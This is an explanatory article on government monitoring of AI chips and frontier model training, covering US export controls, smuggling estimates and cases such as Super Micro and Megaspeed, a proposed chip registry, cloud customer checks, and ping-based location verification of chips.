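# Government monitoring of AI chips and frontier model development

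## What AI chips and training runs are, and why governments want to monitor them

Government monitoring of advanced AI covers both the specialized chips that AI systems run on and the models that leading companies build with them. Some of this is already law. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and the European Union imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Much of the rest is still only proposed, including an international chip register and hardware that could let rival governments verify what a chip had computed. Chips and models belong in one subject because building a frontier model requires a very large number of chips, which are physical objects that can be counted.

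### From chips to models

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as building and running AI models requires. The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for video graphics. Google and Amazon design their own kinds. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, puts the 2022 launch price of Nvidia's H100 at $34,000 and a single AI chip's power draw at around 1,000 watts, about what a microwave oven uses. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers.

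Manufacturers build the chips into servers, computers that each hold several chips (eight in one common Nvidia model). To train a large model, a company links thousands of chips through fast networking inside a data center, an industrial building with heavy cooling and a large power connection. These buildings have grown quickly. In early 2024 an AI supercomputer drew up to dozens of megawatts, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by Sastry, Heim and 17 others from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers, the largest above 1,000 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of one, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at $32 billion.

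A training run produces a model, which begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The chips pass data through the model, measure how far the output is from what the developer wants, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat, often for months. The total number of FLOP used is the model's training compute ("compute" is the field's word for computing power). Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so frontier training now needs buildings large enough to see in satellite photographs.

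Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total is large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so somebody who holds the weights can run it in many places. Training the model requires a cluster of thousands of chips, which is why most monitoring proposals concentrate on the training run.

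### One chip, from designer to data center

Nvidia sends its chip designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and joins them to fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Records of the chips are about as good at this stage as they will ever be, because Nvidia knows how many it ordered and TSMC knows how many it delivered. A government with access to TSMC's books could therefore count most of the world's new supply. The main gap would be Huawei's chips, which come from a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of the total in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

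The chip then goes to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, and it may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it. Each seller knows its own buyer but may not know where the chip goes after that. Nvidia, which divides its customers into direct and indirect ones, has to estimate where some of its chips end up. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, it attributed 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe. OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China* relays a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia after the US Commerce Department asked it to look into how its products had reached China. The request for spot checks suggests that Nvidia did not have a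 full record of who held its chips.

American officials know even less about where chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or users or require a license to do so. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that US law enforcement has little chance to notice or stop diversion because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but factories elsewhere make them. Diversion means moving a chip from its approved destination or user to a forbidden one. BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, finds gaps in enforcement. Tao Burga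 of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had "no reliable way" to know where chips would end up after the first export.

Chips become easier to track again once they reach a data center. The operator knows which chips it has, where they are and how much power they draw. Most AI developers rent chips over the internet, and outside China they rent them mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record each customer's use for billing. These records already include the type of chip, the hours of use and the network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But each set of records covers only one provider, and the records leave out companies that train on their own chips.

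### Why compute is the input that governments can watch

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute, and need skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government that wants to influence AI development should focus on compute, because it has four properties that the other inputs lack.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they use conspicuous amounts of power, land and cooling, and outsiders can find many of them without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database compiled from satellite images, building permits and other open sources. The 13 large American sites in it held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of one H100 chip), or about 15 percent of the total delivered to customers by late 2025. The other 85 percent was elsewhere. An owner could hide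 a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, at a cost. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that finding a data center does not identify the models inside it, and that most large data centers mainly do ordinary computing.

Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's. Data, published algorithms and leaked weights are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

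The third property is quantifiability. An official can calculate a cluster's maximum speed by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, but no comparable calculation exists for the talent of a research team. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would, at full speed, complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Both numbers were reporting thresholds in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so a real training run would take longer, but the calculation still gives an upper limit on how much training computation a given building can perform in a year.

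The last property is that few suppliers make the chips, so a government has only a handful of companies to deal with. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change. Ansari warns that the window in which its concentration makes hardware rules practicable is narrowing, while the hardware needs years of development. Using this leverage may also weaken it. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that each new layer of American conditions can give China another reason to rely on its own chips, which Washington does not control.

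Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, but the order is hard to dispute. It is easier to dispute how much a government learns from compute alone. The paper itself lists the main doubts: better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, a narrow biology model might be dangerous even at a small scale, developers might learn to spread training over many sites, and close monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone entirely. Their case holds up best for the largest training runs, which use too many chips to hide cheaply.

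### BIS and the American chip controls

BIS writes the export rules, decides on license applications and investigates violations. It gets information from trade and licensing data, intelligence agencies, tips, companies that report their own lapses, and officials' visits to buyers abroad. For most of this period it had little money for this work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives BIS's annual budget as $191 million and calculates that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The White House asked for a 64 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026. Congress approved 23 percent, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

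The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Its stated reasons were China's military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and China's surveillance of its own citizens. A second rule of the same name (2023) updated the controls. Since November 2023 they have also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. BIS restated this point in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, evidently because it thought some exporters had missed it.

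The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then partly relaxed the controls later that year. In January 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began to consider licenses for Nvidia's much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can check such promises inside China, where a buyer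 can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot import the chips from renting them in third countries to get around the controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand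 also need a license, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. The 2025 worldwide framework has formally ended.

### Three purposes, and the facts that each one needs

The first purpose of monitoring is to enforce these controls. It is also the most urgent in Washington, given Epoch AI's median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. An enforcement officer needs to know where each controlled chip is, who holds it and who owns the holder. Since November, the officer also needs to know who rents it and how much they use. The officer usually doesn't need to know which model the chips trained, because an unlicensed chip in Shenzhen is a violation even if it has never been switched on. Ansari points out that the controls depend on being able to check all this after the sale but don't provide a way to do it.

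Early warning requires different information. A government wants to learn, before the public does, that a company is building a model that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. It needs to know who is training the model, how much compute they are using, what the model can do in tests, and how well the company guards the weights. The location of the chips hardly helps, because the most capable American models come from companies that lawfully own or rent their chips, and the same racks could be training a frontier model or running a search engine. A cloud provider could report that a customer had used an enormous amount of compute, but only the developer, or an examiner with access to the model, can report what the resulting model can do. Sastry and colleagues explain that the warning has to come early because once someone has published or stolen the weights, copies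 can run on modest hardware that no regulator is likely to find, and because some dangers could arise inside the company before any release. They add that a government file of such reports would attract spies.

The third purpose is to check agreements between states. If two governments agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each would want a count of all the other's chips, including undeclared ones, and evidence of what the declared chips had computed. A government can't fine a rival for a false report, as a regulator can fine a company, so the evidence must be convincing without relying on the rival's word, and it must not reveal the rival's secrets. But Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers themselves, and that the tools a treaty would most need, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least developed.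 Ansari cites an estimate that such functions could take up to four years to develop and four more to reach enough chips. Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than require hardware that nobody can tamper with.

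## Counting chips, registering their owners and checking buyers

Nobody knows how many AI chips have reached China illegally. Published estimates rest on indictments, press investigations and Chinese resellers' advertisements, and their ranges are very wide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed, and it gives the median cited earlier of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the low end is right, smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China, and investigators have already found most of it. At 1.6 million, smugglers would have supplied more of China's computing power than lawful imports and Chinese factories together.

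### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch's researchers estimated the flow from both ends. On the export side, they added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which covered about 157,000 chips, or almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This assumption is the largest source of uncertainty on the export side, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient to establish the actual rate. Their median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

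Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips. The published figure combines this result with the export-side estimate, which gets more weight.

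Epoch took much of the reseller method from CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated how many chips they had claimed an average of about 1,200 per listing for complete servers and 400 for loose cards. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

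Two similar figures for 2024 and 2025 combined use different units. Epoch's figure is 466,000 physical chips, with a range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, or about 378,000 physical chips. The units differ because newer chips are faster. In Epoch's figures, one B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

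The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch reused CNAS's assumptions about resellers. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The evidence shows that smuggling is large, probably hundreds of thousands of chips, but not whether it is growing or shrinking after the arrests of 2026.

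### How chips leave the lawful supply chain

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting the chips out of port, and reshipping them through other countries. The amounts vary widely. Epoch's list includes a college student with six chips, a Shenzhen merchant with 60, and companies accused of moving tens of thousands.

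In September 2026 C4ADS (2026) mapped routes that were still active. It traced Chinese universities' purchases of 56 restricted Nvidia chips and found 50 shipments that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but a university laboratory can do useful research with them, and purchases this small are hard for an exporter to notice. C4ADS also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips, the same amount reporters have attributed to Megaspeed.

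The largest prosecution involves people connected with the server maker Super Micro. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who cofounded the company, and two others, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers from Super Micro. Company-1 was an ordinary foreign customer on paper, but it could not have stored or used the quantities it bought. Brokers who worked closely with the defendants allegedly sent most of the servers on to China.

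The orders came to $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI estimates bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. The indictment traces $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, and Epoch assumes in its model that at least half of the full $2.5 billion worth got there. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

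Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a less certain case. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, most of which seem to have been Blackwell chips. Epoch considers it possible that none of them were diverted.

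### How a chip registry would work

The Megaspeed discrepancy came to light because somebody compared imports with equipment on site. A chip registry would make that comparison routine. American exporters must already keep records of their sales for five years, but each company holds its own, and no public authority combines them into a running account of who has which chip. Sastry and colleagues have proposed an international version in which producers and resellers would report every transfer. A working registry would need five steps:

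1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique serial number and reports it, with the chip's model and date of production. The new entries should match the number of working chips that the factory delivered.
2. The chip designer reports the first sale, usually to a server maker. The server maker then records which chips it has put into which server, because later buyers trade in servers.
3. At every later sale the seller reports the transfer and the buyer confirms it. Until the buyer confirms, the seller remains responsible for the chip. Long leases and moves to another country would need reports too.
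4. When a chip fails or becomes obsolete, its owner reports its retirement and supplies proof, such as a recycler's certificate. Without proof, a smuggler could write off working chips as broken and then ship them.
5. Officials regularly reconcile the entries, first for the whole supply and then for each owner.

Reconciliation checks whether the chip counts add up. Across the whole registry, the number of chips made should equal the number in unsold stock, plus those with registered owners, plus those retired. For a single owner, the number on site should equal the opening stock plus purchases, minus sales and retirements. Megaspeed received 136,000 chips and had no sales or retirements on record, so it should have had all 136,000 on site.

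Officials can use an unexplained gap to decide where to ask questions, but it doesn't prove smuggling. The missing chips could be in a warehouse, in transit, away for repair or at a site that nobody has catalogued. A registry would help mainly by legally requiring the owner to explain the gap by a deadline. At present, investigators usually have to build a case before they can get an answer.

Comparing countries' customs records already provides a rough check on chip shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap is suggestive, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Two countries may classify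 the same goods differently, or one may record where goods were made and the other where they last stopped. Unlike customs totals, a registry of serial numbers could identify the servers behind such a discrepancy.

Records of first sales would not be enough to show where chips are. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue, $23.7 billion, to customers in Singapore, but less than 2 percent of its revenue came from goods it shipped there, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices, so an official with only the invoices would have put a large share of the world's AI chips in the wrong country.

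A registry's records can also be consistent and still be wrong. Company-1 could have confirmed every delivery and kept reporting the servers as its own after the brokers took them. Serial number labels are easy to move to other equipment, and the federal indictments have exposed "fake products" as well as shadow data centers in Southeast Asia, according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*. An identity built into the chip's circuits is harder to transfer, but someone still has to query the chip. A registry therefore needs an independent check on location, either by inspectors or by timing signals to the chip.

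A registry that began with new production would have a gap until the roughly 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025 wore out. Regulators could ask current owners to register, and large cloud companies could comply from their own inventories. Smugglers' customers would not register, and Huawei's chips would be missing unless China took part. A registry would therefore work best for new American-designed chips held in large numbers, and its coverage would improve as older chips became less useful. The bookkeeping would probably cost little compared with a server priced at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Protecting the records could cost more, since a complete list of who owns the world's AI chips would be valuable to spies and competitors.

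### Checking buyers and shipments

Exporters make the first check on a buyer. They are supposed to find out who owns the customer, what it does and whether the order makes sense. Warning signs include a new company with no history in computing and a buyer without enough power or floor space for its order. The alleged facts about Company-1 closely match the second. This system is weak because the exporter earns money from the sale it is supposed to question. C4ADS also points to gaps in the controls, including resale by non-Chinese third parties and unresolved requirements for screening by overseas chip factories.

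BIS also does its own end-use checks, either before it grants a license or after the goods have arrived. An American official visits the buyer, confirms that it is a real business at the stated address, and looks for the goods. In China these visits need the government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can put it on the much stricter Entity List. The policy gives foreign governments a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't increase the number of BIS inspectors.

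A visit also shows only what is on site that day. Companies run similar checks. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as allegedly smuggled. Repeated, unannounced visits would be harder to prepare for, but they would cost more and need the host country's permission.

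Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China. People in the supply chain told Reuters about trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Some were on the boxes or inside the packaging, and in one 2024 case some were inside the servers. Investigators had used the technique for decades with other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

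Trackers can show that a server has left the warehouse where its buyer claims to keep it, which paperwork can't do. They suit investigations of particular suspects but are much less useful for monitoring millions of chips, because resellers know to look for them and a tracker in the packaging is lost as soon as somebody unpacks the server.

### Nvidia and Jensen Huang, November to December 2026

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

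The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on November 12 and that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. On November 23 Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as chief executive and director, after hearing from senior levels of the US government. He still heads the company. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and a new board committee oversees export controls.

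On December 3, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a complete Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, he now described a vast supply chain with leaks along the way.

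His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is more careful. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. This claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if tens of thousands of chips had gone to China. He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he had given Alice Huang no confidential information, and that he had not thought she was a spy. He also said Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

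Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Although the public evidence does not establish that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, it does show that the company, the best informed in the supply chain, either did not know where many of its chips had gone or did not say. That strengthens the case for giving the records to someone who does not profit from the sales.

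### The November 2026 rule on data centers abroad

BIS announced its new rule on November 16, four days after Huang's resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal, though the problem is older. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that when the Commerce Department dropped the worldwide licensing framework in May 2025, it left an opening for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries to buy Blackwell chips without a license. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought they had very likely done so at scale. In May 2026, BIS issued a reminder that such sales needed a license, but it did not require data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

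The November rule also covers data centers that no Chinese company owns, if the exporter knows that they serve Chinese customers above the set limit. The 132-page text requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership, CyberScoop reports. The separate license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries rests on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which let the agency skip the usual advance notice and public comment.

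Much will depend on what counts as an exporter's knowledge. Under the export regulations, it includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. But an exporter sees the data center's customers at most once, before the sale. The operator can take on new customers a month later, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in another country. The rule gives exporters a strong reason to demand customer lists and contractual promises, but it is less clear how BIS will learn that a promise has been broken unless operators have to keep reporting after the chips arrive.

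### Renting chips without moving them

The rule deals with rented computing power, which a registry of chips and their owners could never show. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for 100 days. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The developer would get about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a very large model. The registry would still be correct, because every chip would still be in Malaysia with its registered owner.

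Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, told the December hearing of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in this way. The smuggling estimates exclude such use. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American export controls generally permitted it, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. China therefore has access to more computing power than its own stock of legal and smuggled chips provides.

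To see this use, a government needs information from cloud providers. The usual proposal borrows the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Before renting out a large cluster, a provider would verify the customer's identity, find out who ultimately owns it and record who would use the chips. It would then add up each customer's use over time. Providers already measure use for billing, so most of the new work is verifying who the customer is. A customer could divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only a modest amount, so some authority would also have to combine the providers' reports.

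The United States has assembled only parts of such a system. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of chips much as it controls their export, and sent the bill to the Senate.

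Meanwhile BIS has attached conditions to the sale of the chips. Its January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their remote users and demonstrate "sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule also sets conditions on chip sales to data centers in other countries. These conditions can reach foreign operators, whom an American cloud law might not, but they don't give BIS a general record of who is renting what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar, the government can't know how China is using computing power or how companies get around the existing policies.

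Customer checks would burden lawful users. Small companies would have to hand over ownership documents to rent chips, and customers outside the United States might choose providers that asked fewer questions. A high threshold for checks would avoid most of this, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once. But if the threshold were too high, a developer could more easily split a training run among providers unnoticed.

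### Distillation

A developer can also benefit from chips that it neither owns nor rents. In distillation, it sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the computation that made those answers good. A cloud provider would see only ordinary use of a finished model, and a chip registry would show no problem because the chips are where they should be.

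An April 2026 investigation by the House Select Committee on China, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), treated smuggling and distillation as parts of one campaign. The remedies differ, though. The company that runs the stronger model is best placed to notice distillation, for instance when many new accounts send similar questions in bulk, and it can close the accounts or limit what they receive. Governments can restrict access to the model itself. American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026.

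Distillation reduces the computation a developer needs to catch up, but the developer still needs chips to train its own model on the stronger model's answers. If its model becomes popular, the developer will need many more chips to serve users.

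## Verifying where an exported chip is

Catching an owner who registers a chip in Singapore but keeps it in Shenzhen requires either inspecting the chip in person or verifying its location remotely. The leading remote method, ping-based location verification, times how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. This can often prove that a chip is outside China, which is most of what an export officer wants to know, though it can't identify a street address.

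### Timing a reply

The method depends on a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer stores in a protected part of the chip. The manufacturer also records a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them. One check takes five steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, which engineers call a landmark, picks a long random number, sends it to the chip over the internet and starts a clock.
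2. The chip signs the number, which means that it computes a code that only its secret key could produce from that number.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key. Because the number was random, nobody could have computed the signature beforehand and kept it somewhere closer to the server.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks can repeat the check from other directions.

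The signal has to cover the distance twice, and the chip needs some time to compute the signature. The distance therefore has an upper limit:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a message and its reply would travel 5,200 km. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond (ms) and would need just over 17 ms for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 ms, and signing takes the chip at least 1 ms, the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. It could be in Singapore, peninsular Malaysia or Sumatra, but it can't be in Shenzhen. A reply in under 13 ms would rule out all of China, because the south coast of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore.

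The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Subtracting more could make the chip look closer than it is, while subtracting nothing would give a valid but looser limit on its distance.

Internet traffic travels more slowly than light in empty space because signals in ordinary glass fiber cover only about 200 km per ms, cables rarely run straight, and routers add delays. A verifier could use the speed in fiber to get a tighter limit, 400 km in the example, but the limit would no longer be certain because some radio links and newer kinds of fiber are faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a private fiber line can return replies faster than a verifier would expect from ordinary internet traffic. This can mislead a system that estimates distance from typical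 delays, but it can't break a limit based on the speed of light.

Congestion only adds time, so a verifier can send many pings and keep the fastest reply. IAPS estimates that timing methods are accurate to between roughly 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. A dense network of landmarks also helps, because a chip must lie within the distance limits measured from all of them.

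### Borders, added delay and stolen keys

Locating a chip to within hundreds of kilometers is precise enough for Singapore and Japan. IAPS used Japan and China as a worked example, based on measured internet delays. Fukuoka is about 880 km from Shanghai, so light needs almost 6 ms for the round trip. A server near Fukuoka should get a reply from a data center there well before that, too soon for the reply to have come from Shanghai.

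Land borders are much harder. If a data center is 50 km from a restricted country and has a landmark right beside it, light could reach the border and return in a third of a millisecond. An uncertainty of even 1 ms in the signing time adds 150 km to the limit, so the check no longer excludes the other side. A more distant landmark is worse because a signal in fiber travels at two-thirds of the speed of light, which makes the calculated limit one and a half times the true distance even over a perfectly straight cable. A chip 200 km from the landmark gets a limit of at least 300 km, so the check can't clear it if restricted territory begins 250 km from the same landmark. Sites in northern Vietnam, for example, may need a landmark inside the building or a visit from an inspector. Mark Dalton's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, November 2026), written for a think tank that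 favors limited government, warns that smugglers could deliberately choose sites in such ambiguous areas.

A dishonest owner can also delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther from the server than it is. The owner can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign a reply until it receives the server's number. If a computer in Singapore passed the number on to a chip in Shenzhen and returned the signature, the trip to Shenzhen and back would still take more than 17 ms.

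The value of this one-way protection depends on what officials want to know. IAPS separates an anti-smuggling problem, in which officials only want to know that a chip is outside certain countries, from the general problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere. Adding delay in the anti-smuggling case only makes the owner fail the check and attract attention, but in the general case an owner can shift the estimated position by adding different delays for different landmarks. IAPS thought the anti-smuggling version was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible but found several unresolved issues with the general one.

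The timing shows only where the key is, so if someone with physical access to a chip copied its key, another machine in an approved country could reply in its place. In the 2026 conference paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of the chips in small tests. This is promising but doesn't yet solve the problem, because a real system would have to distinguish millions of chips as they aged.

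### Satellites, networks and inspections

There are several alternatives to ping timing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, evaluates them all by four criteria. Roughly defined, these are verifiability (an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to be useful), security (a cheating owner cannot easily falsify the result) and repeatability (officials can repeat the check later). The accuracy figures in kilometers and meters below are from IAPS.

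| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Main weakness | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping timing | Trusted servers time a signed reply from the chip | About 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise near borders, and depends on the key staying secret | Yes |
| Satellite positioning | The device calculates its position from GPS signals and reports it | About 3 to 100 m | False signals are cheap to produce, and real ones may not reach indoors | No |
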